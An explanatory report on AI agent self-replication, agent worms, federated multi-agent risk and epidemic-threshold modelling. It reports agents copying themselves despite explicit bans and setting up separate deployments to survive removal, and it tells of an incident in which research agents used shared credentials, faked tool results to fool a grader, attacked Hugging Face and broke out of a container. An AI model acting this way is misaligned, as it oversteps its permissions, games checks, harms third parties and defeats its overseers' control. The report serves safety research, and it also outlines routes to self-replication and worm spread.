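Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that one of OpenAI's automated testing systems found instructions of this kind, which made an agent carry out a harmful task and copy the instructions into an outgoing email or file. OpenAI saw this only in simulations, and its published examples show a single agent copying the instructions, not a chain of agents.

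### Personality self-replicators

An agent can also act as a "personality self-replicator", making a new agent by copying only its text files, which take up about 50 kilobytes for OpenClaw. The new agent calls a hosted model, so the model itself isn't copied. If its owner has a hosting account, an OpenClaw agent can use it to create a server and start the new instance there, which is the sort of work good coding agents do every day.

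Spreading through messages and files takes far less skill than copying weights. A personality self-replicator doesn't have to transfer and install a model, which is where Claude Opus 4 usually failed in Palisade's experiments. It also doesn't need to break into a computer if it has a hosting account or can use a free one.

Paying for the model is probably harder. A free server may be enough for the harness, but the model company charges for the text the agent sends and receives. People have tried to make agents fund themselves through freelance work, prediction markets and new cryptocurrency tokens, but many of these attempts fail. The reported successes are hard to check because some of the people reporting them also sell guides to making money with agents.

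The company that hosts the model can still cut off such a copy. It may also be well placed to find related copies, because each one sends the contents of its personality files with its requests, and these files are nearly identical until the copies start to diverge. But the company can't easily tell whether a group of similar agents has escaped or belongs to a customer who wanted several.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

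By April 2026, the OpenClaw project's own data showed more than 40,000 active instances. Many owners had connected their agents to messaging apps, and some agents posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents there read text from strangers while holding their owners' credentials, which are the conditions a worm needs to spread.

Much less is certain about what the agents on Moltbook did of their own accord. Some posts may have been nearly spontaneous, but owners had heavily prompted others, and people could pose as agents and write posts themselves. An agent's post claiming that it had copied itself would therefore be poor evidence. Hosting records showing a second instance running without its owner's knowledge would be much stronger evidence.

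The same caution applies to Moltbunker, a project that advertised encrypted hosting where agents could run and copy themselves with no company in charge. If it worked, it would remove one of the easiest ways to shut down a personality self-replicator, but it looked more like a cryptocurrency scam than a functioning service. The idea is still technically plausible, and somebody else could build it.

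Neither AgentWorm nor Zha and Wang's worm ran on Moltbook or any other public network. Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly than theirs, because people might notice strange requests, other messages would compete for the agents' attention, and some owners would have changed the default settings. Their projection that the worm could infect most of the 40,000 instances also depends on how many other agents each instance interacts with.

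### How this compares with copying weights

| | Agent worm | Personality self-replicator | Copy with its own weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What moves | A passage of text | About 50 kilobytes of files | 119 gigabytes in Palisade's main tests |
| Time per new agent | Under two minutes in one AgentWorm example | Probably minutes, if hosting and payment are ready | About 54 minutes in Palisade's demonstration, and days on cheap TV boxes |
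| Dependence on a model company | Uses whatever model each victim already has | Needs an account with at least one company | None |
| Removal | Each owner deletes the text, but reinfection is possible | The model or hosting company closes the account | Someone finds and shuts down each machine |
| Likely severity | Depends on what the infected agents can access | Mostly scams, spam and stolen computing power for now | Depends on the model, and nobody can withdraw it or restore its safeguards |

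The worm can spread only as fast as agents check their messages, so an agent that checks once a day can't pass it on in two minutes. But an AgentWorm infection needs no rented server, and the victims pay for the computing power.

A worm or a personality self-replicator is likely to cause trouble sooner than a copy with its own weights, because current agents already have most of the necessary skills. The harm would probably resemble that of computer viruses, which cost a great deal of money every year without threatening civilisation.

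### When is an agent worm a loss of control?

The owner of an infected agent has lost control of it, just as the owner of a laptop with a virus has. If the worm makes agents fetch orders from an attacker's website, as one version of AgentWorm did, a person still directs them. The agents then form a botnet, which investigators can treat much like any other.

A worm that nobody directs isn't necessarily a new kind of problem. The Morris worm spread further than its author intended, and administrators removed it by cleaning and patching their machines. An agent worm whose text stays the same would call for a similar response. It might be easier to remove, since deleting a paragraph from a file is simpler than repairing an operating system.

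The case for calling this spread loss of control is stronger if the agents plan ways to resist removal, for example by putting the text back after an owner deletes it. In the Mind Viruses chains, some texts became more infectious, but no agent had to plan this. Sonnet 4.6 instead removed the text.

The risk also depends on what the infected agents are responsible for. A hobbyist can turn off an OpenClaw agent for a week with little harm. A hospital that relies on agents to order medicines might have to keep infected ones running while it looks for a replacement. The most serious case would be an AI company's internal agents, which have access to the strongest models and may help to build the next ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that an agent influenced by an AI-supremacy text could try to undermine safety research. A worm could reach such an agent through a less privileged one,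 as in Zha and Wang's test.

A worm would most clearly go from malware to loss of control if it led infected agents to open their own accounts and start new instances there. Cleaning the original agent would then leave its copies running under accounts the owner doesn't know about. Neither AgentWorm nor Zha and Wang's worm did this, but OpenClaw agents already have the tools to set up another instance.

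## What agents have done without being told to spread

Most of the copying experiments tested whether agents could replicate when asked to. Palisade told its agents to replicate, the Fudan team did so in its main trials, and Guan and colleagues built their worm to spread. These results show agents' ability to replicate, but not their tendency to do so when their instructions leave the matter open. A very able agent might have no such tendency.

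An agent might copy itself unprompted for at least three reasons:

- Copying helps with the job. An agent that has to keep a website responsive might start more instances of itself when traffic rises.
- Copying keeps the agent running when somebody tries to shut it down, perhaps only because it can't finish the job once it is off.
- The agent treats having more copies as a goal in itself, whatever its job.

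These reasons call for different precautions. A clear limit on the number of instances may be enough for an agent that copies itself only to complete a task, but an agent that pursues copies for their own sake would try to get around the limit. So far there is decent evidence of agents copying themselves to complete a task, thin evidence of copying to avoid shutdown, and no good evidence of copying as a goal. AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously in the evaluations behind its December 2025 report.

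### Copying as part of the job

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory gave agents a job in which copying is normal. They ran each agent as a service on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, a widely used program that starts, stops and counts instances of software across many machines. The agent had to keep its workload at a healthy level as requests came in, and to "take appropriate measures" if the load got too high. The instructions didn't mention copying, but the agent could run commands on the cluster, including a short one that starts more instances of a service.

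The researchers tested 18 models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, and ran ten trials on each of the 21 configurations. They counted an agent as having replicated if it started at least one new instance of itself, but as having completed the task only if it reached three instances and the load returned to normal.

Agents were therefore meant to copy themselves and could not pass otherwise, so a high replication rate mostly shows that a model can run a cluster. The overuse rate, the share of trials in which an agent made more instances than the job needed, is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both replicated in every trial, but Claude started 20 new instances over its ten trials, just enough to go from one to three each time. Qwen started 66 in total, with too many in every trial. GPT-4o started too many in only one trial, but its total of 38 suggests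 that it started around 20 in that trial.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues conclude that over half of the agents show a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. In the load test, 14 of the 21 configurations created more instances than needed at least once, and seven did so in at least half of their trials. "Uncontrolled" seems too strong. Running seven instances where three would do is wasteful, but the instances all ran on the operator's own cluster and appeared in its list of services, and anyone with the right permissions could have deleted them with a short command.

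The copies also differed between models. Each new instance of an open-weight model loaded the weights, while Claude, GPT and Gemini agents copied only their software and settings, and the copies still called their developers' servers. Kubernetes handled most of the replication in both cases, so the agents needed far less skill than Palisade's. Even so, Qwen3-8B sometimes copied the wrong service, choosing the first in alphabetical order instead of its own.

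In a variation of the load test, the researchers told four of the models that they were not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources. Some replicated anyway, which is more worrying than the overuse figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating, and OpenAI's o4-mini went from replicating in nine of ten trials to two, but Qwen3-32B, with its extended reasoning switched off, still replicated in nine. In the paper's text, the researchers praise the Claude models for complying perfectly, but their results table shows Claude Sonnet 4 replicating in all ten trials despite the ban.

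The ban was strange because the agent couldn't complete the task without using more resources, so it had to break one instruction or the other. Read literally, the ban also ruled out almost any command, since almost every command uses some resources. A limit such as "never run more than three instances" would have tested obedience more fairly. Still, some agents copied themselves against an explicit prohibition because the job seemed to require it, and users often give agents conflicting instructions.

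### Copying to avoid being shut down

In the same study's second scenario, an automated process kept removing the agent's instances to free up resources. The agent's stated mission was to keep its service continuously available. It was warned that services might be scaled down, advised to watch the number of instances, and told to act if the number fell.

An agent could respond by adding instances to its existing deployment, the group of instances that Kubernetes manages together, but the process would go on removing them. Or it could set up a separate deployment, which the researchers call an escape. The results for a selection of models show how much behaviour changed between the two scenarios:

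| Model | Load test: replicated | Load test: made too many | Removal test: replicated | Removal test: set up a separate deployment | Removal test: made too many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
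| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 10% | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Between the two scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 went from never overshooting to overshooting in nine trials out of ten, and Qwen2.5-72B went from always overshooting to never doing so. These changes are so large that it makes little sense to describe a model as having a single tendency to replicate. A company that tested only the load scenario would have ranked these two models in the wrong order for the other scenario.

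We can't tell from this scenario whether the agents were trying to survive, because surviving was the same thing as doing their job. An employee whose task is to keep a website up would probably also set up new servers if the existing ones were disappearing. Spare instances are a sensible precaution when something keeps deleting them, so it isn't clear how many were "too many". The researchers also scored a separate deployment as completing the task, while an agent that let the cluster reclaim resources would have failed. Even with this encouragement, 14 of the 21 configurations never set up a separate deployment.

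A variant of the load test comes closer to isolating the effect of a threat. The researchers kept the ban on using resources and added one sentence saying that an agent that failed its task would be shut down and replaced. If agents copy themselves to survive, this should have made them more willing to break the ban. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still never replicated, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B replicated exactly as often as before. Only o4-mini changed. It replicated in three trials out of ten rather than two, and overshot in two rather than none. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the threat probably had no measurable effect, although Zhang, Yu and colleagues see a concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake.

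Two broader reports, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) and its version 1.5 (February 2026), also cover self-replication. The *Agent Matrix* paper cites both for the point that testing what agents can do is not enough to establish risk. Everyone who wrote the *Agent Matrix* paper also worked on the July report, and at least one of them worked on the update, so the three do not independently confirm each other.

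### How much such tests can show

The October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues gives criteria for judging studies like this one. Three of its authors independently assessed whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. The review classed a study as speculative if it clearly failed any of these criteria.

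The review's rating for autonomous replication rests on the Fudan and AISI studies, not on the *Agent Matrix*, but the same questions are useful here. The load test measures whether agents make more instances than they need. It is a poor measure of whether they would spread beyond their operator's control, because they never had to leave the cluster or keep going after someone told them to stop. The results might apply to a hobbyist who gives an agent full control of a small cluster, but are less likely to apply to a company that caps the number of instances. Zhang, Yu and colleagues defend their simple scenarios by comparing them to crash tests, which is reasonable for finding out what affects an agent's behaviour. But crash tests are useful because engineers know roughly how the results relate to real accidents, and nobody yet knows how the results of replication tests relate to replication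 in real deployments.

Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence exists but it has serious limitations. None of the 19 studies they reviewed scored well on the question about real use. They also chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null results, so the published evidence probably makes agents look somewhat worse than they are.

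Better laboratory studies may not solve this. According to the review, a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. Nobody should release a capable agent on the open internet to see whether it copies itself. Accidents are therefore valuable evidence, although they lack a control group.

### The message boards at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an accident of this kind. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August, and METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. The METR report is by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research who spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of its models for the analysis and could redact non-public information.

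In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. The episode began on 12 May, when an agent in one of these training runs couldn't reach a file it needed. It reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note in a store of software packages that many agents shared: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents came across such notes the next day and began adding their own. They didn't have to break in, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to the store.

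By late June, agents had also found a way to gain administrator rights over the store and were sharing techniques and credentials on the board. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to a test in which agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the store crashed under the traffic. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the old messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

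Agents had a new board running the day after the store was wiped. They had no old messages to read, but OpenAI notes that it had trained the model behind most of this activity during the weeks when the earlier boards existed. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply over one of the training runs.

### How about 700 agents joined an attack

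The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of secret text as proof. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and many of these are probably impossible, though OpenAI hadn't intended that. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198. Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to end up on the board.

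OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 found the main board, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret text without breaking in, and they could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the paper describing the test, and expected a grader to check their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this grader, although according to METR, OpenAI ran no such check.

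This led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records showing how the grading worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning it got Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal files, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the servers. More agents joined after each success. About 700 took part in total, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. They ran code on 41 production workers (the processes that handle users' data), gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

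The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. METR found that they joined anyway because they expected the research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, so the agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions.

A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July.

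### Coordination and inherited notes, not copying

None of this was self-replication. OpenAI had started all the agents that took part, and the group grew because running agents found the board, not because agents created more agents. Neither report describes an agent copying model weights out of OpenAI, but that doesn't establish that it didn't happen. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security compromise, and OpenAI's report does not specify whether anyone checked specifically for copied weights.

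The closest the agents came to copying themselves was installing a small control program on Hugging Face's machines. The program fetched commands and sent back results, as ordinary malware does. It contained no model and would have had nothing to run once the agents stopped sending it commands.

Work did pass from one agent to another. The agent that started the main board, which called itself PHASEONE10841, met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and sent it notes so that the research could continue. The newcomer then organised several projects involving hundreds of agents in total, and was responsible for roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that came from the newcomer.

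The agents also developed rules for working together. They set up mailboxes, claimed ownership of shared files, and could put each other's plans on hold. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

The notes remained after the agents that wrote them had stopped running. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, in a separate test, found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access. That same day, other agents broke out of the store's container onto the machine underneath. The earlier agents didn't need to be running for any of this, so a clean-up has to include finding what agents left behind as well as stopping them. OpenAI's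 responders disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

The board resembled an agent worm in that its stored text changed what later readers did, and many of them posted more of it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the incident. But the agents found the board while looking for a way to cheat, and the messages didn't need to include instructions to copy them. A single message could keep influencing agents as long as new ones read the board, whereas a worm spreads only if its readers pass it on.

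In a test that Anthropic described in August 2026, Claude agents sharing a task used self-replicating programs against each other. These programs were not themselves Claude agents, and shutting down the agents' machines would have stopped them. The test adds to the evidence that agents may use copying as a means to an end.

### A boundary that was open by mistake

Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had to find a way out, Claude already had internet access in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. An outside partner had built security tests that told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection on. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in three incidents, and Anthropic later found a fourth. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems downloaded and installed. Claude itself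 did not spread to those systems. Every run involved a single agent working alone. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the tests had been isolated as intended.

### Task-driven excess or resistance to control?

The Hugging Face incident can be read either as agents trying much too hard to pass a test or as early evidence of AI systems that resist human control.

The first reading better fits the agents' attitude to their own survival. They cared a lot about passing and, as far as anyone can tell, very little about continuing to exist. Many volunteered for experiments that could crash their own run, because the results would help the others. Some set up scripts to report how the grading worked after they had been shut down. The agent that proposed these scripts eventually deleted its own, because the script might have hurt its score.

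The agents also reacted rather mildly to losing access. When Hugging Face revoked the credentials, one agent assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another considered getting a new access token for a different service, but then waited too. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July were less passive, but they were also in the middle of a test.

OpenAI's follow-up experiments support the same conclusion. Preliminary results suggest that running the models with the instructions and harness of OpenAI's public products can make attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100 times rarer. A deep-seated drive to resist control would presumably be harder to suppress. But even if attacks become 100 times rarer, some will still occur when a company runs tens of thousands of agents.

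The case for the second reading is that the agents knew they were exceeding their task and did it anyway. They took administrator rights and tried to falsify the record of their own actions. In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents faked tool results, mostly as small trials. METR found that the stated purpose was always to deceive the automated grader, never people. That is reassuring about motive, but the techniques might also work on a person who stood between such an agent and a passing score.

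It is also hard to know how far to trust the agents' stated reasons. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They thought its summaries might make the agents look more innocent or better coordinated than they were.

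On balance, task-driven excess explains more of what happened and needs fewer assumptions. The incident was still more than a security lapse, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. Message boards started as one agent's attempt to get a file. Training rewarded similar behaviour, and agents soon built a new board after OpenAI had wiped the old one. If an agent ever did better in training by copying itself, the same process could make copying a lasting habit, even in jobs that don't need it. No published study has shown this happening, but developers could check for it by tracking how often agents start extra instances as training goes on.

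A clearer test of self-preservation would also help. In the *Agent Matrix*, agents threatened with shutdown always had a service to protect or a task to complete, and most of the Hugging Face agents stopped without any warning they could have reacted to. Researchers could instead let an agent finish its job, tell it that it will be shut down in an hour, and leave it the means to start another instance. If the agent started one with no work left to do, excess effort on a task could not explain the copying.

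## How connecting separate agent systems changes the risk

OpenAI ran all of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so in principle it could have stopped them all. If twenty companies had run those agents, each could have stopped only its own, and only after finding out that they were involved. Federation deliberately divides control this way. It lets a harmful instruction reach more agents, but it can also give their owners a common way to identify agents, trace what they did and warn each other.

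Whether federation adds to the risk depends a lot on whether the agents would connect without it. Federation opens new routes for an infection between agents that would otherwise stay apart, but its shared rules may well make agents safer if they would otherwise connect through unvetted chat apps and tools.

### Three tiers of control

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the framework on multi-agent systems that Australia's industry department published in August 2026. In it, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the rules that any two interacting agents have in common:

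- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can inspect, change or stop any of them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations share agreed rules. Each controls only its own agents, so the agreement and the shared infrastructure have to deal with whatever happens between them.
- In open environments, no common authority exists. An organisation can give its agent a narrow job and few permissions, or let it deal only with agents that have voluntarily adopted the same standards.

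An agent's governance tier depends on whom it deals with, not on how capable it is. The café chain's purchasing agent could pass through all three tiers in one afternoon. It is under singular governance when it reads the chain's own stock database, under federated governance when it orders from the wholesaler under a marketplace's rules, and in an open environment when it searches the web for a cheaper supplier.

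Deals between agents with different owners are still uncommon. Pactum makes negotiating agents and runs them for Walmart, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. Most evidence about agents with different owners therefore comes from laboratory tests and hobbyists' agents.

### Where infection, escape and replication arise

Reid and colleagues use "cascading infection" to describe malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent, as in an agent worm. In a federation, the instructions spread through messages and handoffs between partners. In an open environment, they can also spread between agents that never contact each other, because the agents rely on the same tool, data or reputation scores.

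Some of the framework's evidence comes from Moltbook, where Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from a single source. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed. Reid and colleagues cite both experiments and real cases as evidence of infection through shared tools and data. The CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, includes confirmed incidents involving malicious instructions hidden in the documentation of agent skills. In one of the experiments, backdoors planted through contaminated training data made agents leak confidential information more than 80% of the time. That is good evidence that a contaminated source can compromise the agents that depend on it, but it doesn't show an infection spreading from one company to the next.

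"Substrate escape" happens when someone gets an agent to leave the channels that the shared rules cover. For example, the wholesaler's sales agent might accept an invitation to continue a negotiation in a private chat. The marketplace can then no longer monitor the conversation, and the agent is in an open environment, although its owner never decided to put it there. Despite the name, the agent doesn't have to copy itself or leave its machine. The evidence is a single proof of concept, in which the security firm Zenity Labs got an OpenClaw agent to accept messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram.

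Reid and colleagues place rogue replication in open environments, because nobody there can order a shutdown on every machine. They describe a smaller version inside a single organisation, where someone stops an agent but the sub-agents it started keep running. They cite no incident of rogue replication, only the 2023 tests by Kinniment and colleagues and a 2024 paper on making agents more visible to outsiders. The agents in the 2023 tests completed only the easiest tasks, so the tests help define the danger but are weak evidence that it is likely. The later copying experiments are better evidence that agents can copy themselves, although none involved a federation.

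An agent doesn't need a federation to replicate, but federation could help by giving it partners that sell computing power or have permission to buy it. Nobody has tested whether federation helps in this way.

### How connections could amplify spread

Nobody has measured how much faster a worm or a rogue agent spreads once real organisations connect their agents. Experiments cover parts of the process, and the rest is inference from how the connections work.

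Connecting separate agent systems lets each agent reach more agents. If two companies have ten agents each, there are 45 possible pairs within each company. Letting every agent contact every other adds 100 pairs that cross the company boundary, for a total of 190. To project how their worm would spread through 40,000 OpenClaw agents, Zhang and colleagues assumed that each agent contacts five others per round and that owners clean up 5% of infections per round. In their projection, the worm approaches its maximum spread in seven or eight rounds with the most compliant model, and about 95% of the agents end up infected even with the most resistant one. They measured the chance of infection per contact in experiments, but they assumed the number of contacts and the clean-up rate, which are the two numbers federation is most likely to change.

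Trust can also pass from one partner to the next. Suppose the café chain has vetted the wholesaler, and the wholesaler has vetted a haulier that the café chain has never assessed. If a worm infects the haulier's agent and then the wholesaler's, its text can reach the café chain as a routine delivery update from a trusted supplier. Some experimental evidence suggests that agents accept their peers' claims too readily. In a study that Reid and colleagues cite, adding one persuasive adversarial agent to a debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The study tested a single group of agents, so extending the result to a chain of companies is an inference. A long chain of companies might also slow a worm down, since AgentWorm's direct requests became vaguer each time an agent reworded them.

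An infected agent with few permissions can exceed them by sending requests to an agent that has more. Security researchers call this the "confused deputy" problem. The haulier's agent can't pay anyone from the café chain's account, but the purchasing agent can, and it may treat the request as already approved. Zha and Wang demonstrated the problem between two agents in their worm tests. The problem is probably worse between companies, because the receiving agent often can't check what the other company has authorised.

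Permissions can also be out of date. In a hypothetical case from the framework, a buyer cuts its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Inside one company, a manager could cancel the order, but in this case the seller may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

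Two companies may also run the same model without knowing it, and text that misleads one company's agents will then probably mislead the other's. AgentWorm's success rate varied from 40% to 84% depending on the model, so a federation that runs entirely on a susceptible model is much more vulnerable than a mixed one. Different models share weaknesses too. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of this agreement would be coincidence if the questions had only a few possible answers. These figures describe models, and it is unknown how many partners in real federations share one.

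Logs usually stop at the company boundary, which could delay the clean-up. Each company may notice only one odd request, while the combined records would show that the same message caused all of them. *BlockA2A* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists inconsistent logs and mismatched identity systems among the main weaknesses of current connections between agents. After the Hugging Face attack ended, OpenAI needed a week to link the attack to its own agents. This is only weak evidence about the effect of the boundary, because better monitoring inside OpenAI might have shortened the delay as much as a shared log would have.

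Connecting separate agent systems may also leave nobody able to shut them all down. A marketplace's operator can suspend all the agents on its own platform, but Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator could halt an infection that spreads through several registries and platforms. An operator that tried might also lack legal protection for interrupting other people's business. Each operator's reach is limited because different parties own the systems. It is much less clear how much damage this limit would cause, since administrators cleaned up the Morris worm without a central off switch.

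### When does an infection die out?

Some of these effects change how easily an infection passes between agents, and others change how quickly owners remove it. A standard model from epidemiology combines the two. Each agent is either healthy or infected. An infected agent infects each healthy agent it is linked to at an average rate β. Its owner cleans it at an average rate δ, and it can then be reinfected. The model fits an agent worm if owners delete the worm's text without fixing the weakness that let it in.

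To include the shape of the network, write it as a matrix *A*, with a 1 wherever two agents have a link and a 0 everywhere else. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that agent *i* is infected. While infections are rare,

d*pᵢ*/d*t* ≈ β Σⱼ *Aᵢⱼpⱼ* − δ*pᵢ*.

The sum adds up the infection arriving from the agent's neighbours, and δ*pᵢ* is the effect of cleaning. The fastest-growing pattern of infection grows at the rate βλ₁ − δ, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of *A*. In this approximation, the infection therefore dies out if

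βλ₁/δ < 1.

If every agent has the same number of links, λ₁ equals that number, as *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* explains, and the ratio is then the reproduction number. If some agents have more links than others, λ₁ lies between the average and the largest number of links.

Wang, Chakrabarti and colleagues described this eigenvalue approach in *Epidemic spreading in real networks* (2003), the paper that *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) cites for the threshold. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) extended the result to many other kinds of infection, including those that leave the victim immune. Below the threshold, a small infection dies out exponentially fast, according to *Structural Analysis of Viral Spreading Processes in Social and Communication Networks* (2012).

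Suppose that two companies have ten agents each, and that every agent has a link to all the others in its own company. Let β be 0.1 per link per day and δ be 1 per day, so that an infection lasts a day on average. These rates are only for illustration. The result depends on how the companies connect:

| Connection between the two groups | Links between them | λ₁ | βλ₁/δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
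| None | 0 | 9 | 0.90 |
| One agent in each group shares a link | 1 | 9.11 | 0.91 |
| Each agent has one partner in the other group | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| One agent has links to the whole other group | 10 | 10.47 | 1.05 |
| Every agent has links to all the others | 100 | 19 | 1.90 |

With a single link, λ₁ is the larger solution of λ² − 9λ − 1 = 0, which is about 9.11. The link hardly changes the ratio, whereas fully merging the groups more than doubles it and takes the network well past the threshold. How the companies arrange their links also matters. Ten links spread evenly bring the network exactly to the threshold, but attaching all ten to a single agent takes the network past it. This is a reason to worry about agents that deal with everyone, such as a broker in a marketplace.

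Even at a ratio of 0.91, the second company is at risk, because one link can carry an infection across. If the agent at one end of the link is infected, the chance that it infects its partner before its owner cleans it is 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%. If the same agent has one link to each of 20 companies, the chance that it infects at least one of them is 2/(2 + 1), or about 67%. Below the threshold, the resulting outbreaks will be short, but if the infected agent can make payments, even a short outbreak may be long enough to cause harm.

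The single link matters most if each group is already above the threshold on its own. At a rate of 0.15 per link, for example, each group's ratio is 1.35, so an infection that starts in one company can persist there and have repeated chances to cross the link. Without the link, it could not reach the other company. The combined ratio rises only to 1.37, so a company that looked only at the ratio would miss this main effect of connecting.

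A partner that is slow to clean its agents could also keep reinfecting an organisation that cleans its own promptly. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) simulated a network of several communities, some above their own epidemic threshold and some below it. The infection settled at a lasting level in all of them, because links between communities kept reinfecting those where it would otherwise have died out. The simulation tracks average probabilities, however, so it can't show an infection dying out by chance, which would often happen in groups of ten.

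### Limits of the threshold

The formula predicts more reliably that an infection will die out than that it will spread. *Epidemic threshold and localization of the SIS model on directed complex networks* (2025) reports that the formula gives a lower bound on the true threshold, so an infection below that bound will die out, but one slightly above it may die out too. The shape of the network can also keep an outbreak small. In a ring where each agent has two neighbours and can catch the infection only once, the average number of agents infected is about the same however large the ring is, even when the formula puts the infection above the threshold.

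Many links between agents also work in only one direction. An agent may read a registry every hour without writing to it. The model above assumes infection can travel both ways along every link, and researchers understand one-way networks much less well.

Another assumption is that every new link adds new contact. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points out that if each agent sends a fixed number of messages, more links divide the same messages among more recipients. In the example, each infected agent causes up to 0.9 infections a day across nine links. If it spreads the same messages across 19 links, the rate per link falls from 0.1 to about 0.047 and the ratio stays at 0.9, even in the fully merged network. In that case, federation lets an infection reach more companies but doesn't make it grow faster. Real agents probably fall between these two cases,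 since a new partner usually adds some messages.

The model also has a fixed number of agents, so it fits worms better than self-replication, where an agent adds new members to the network by starting copies of itself. Even for worms, nobody has measured β or δ in a working federation.

### The case for federation

In the same model, a federation could leave its members safer than they were apart. Merging the two groups completely raises λ₁ from 9 to 19, but the members would stay below the threshold if shared warnings shortened the average infection from 24 hours to less than 12.6. If each agent had only one partner in the other company, any reduction from 24 hours would keep them below it.

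Joint monitoring might achieve this, because it can reveal patterns that no single member would notice. Reid and colleagues describe a precedent from 2025, a trial in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customer data. It is unclear whether companies would be as willing to report that their own agents had misbehaved.

Bans on agents would last longer if connected systems shared a way to identify each agent's owner. On Moltbook, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. Banning one agent achieves little if its owner can return with another. A federation can require every agent's identity to be linked to an accountable person or company, so that a ban applies to all of that owner's agents. Open environments have no widely trusted organisation that issues such identities.

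But an infected agent still has a valid identity, so checking who sent a message wouldn't stop the purchasing agent from obeying text from the wholesaler's infected agent. It would help the café chain find the source of a worm afterwards.

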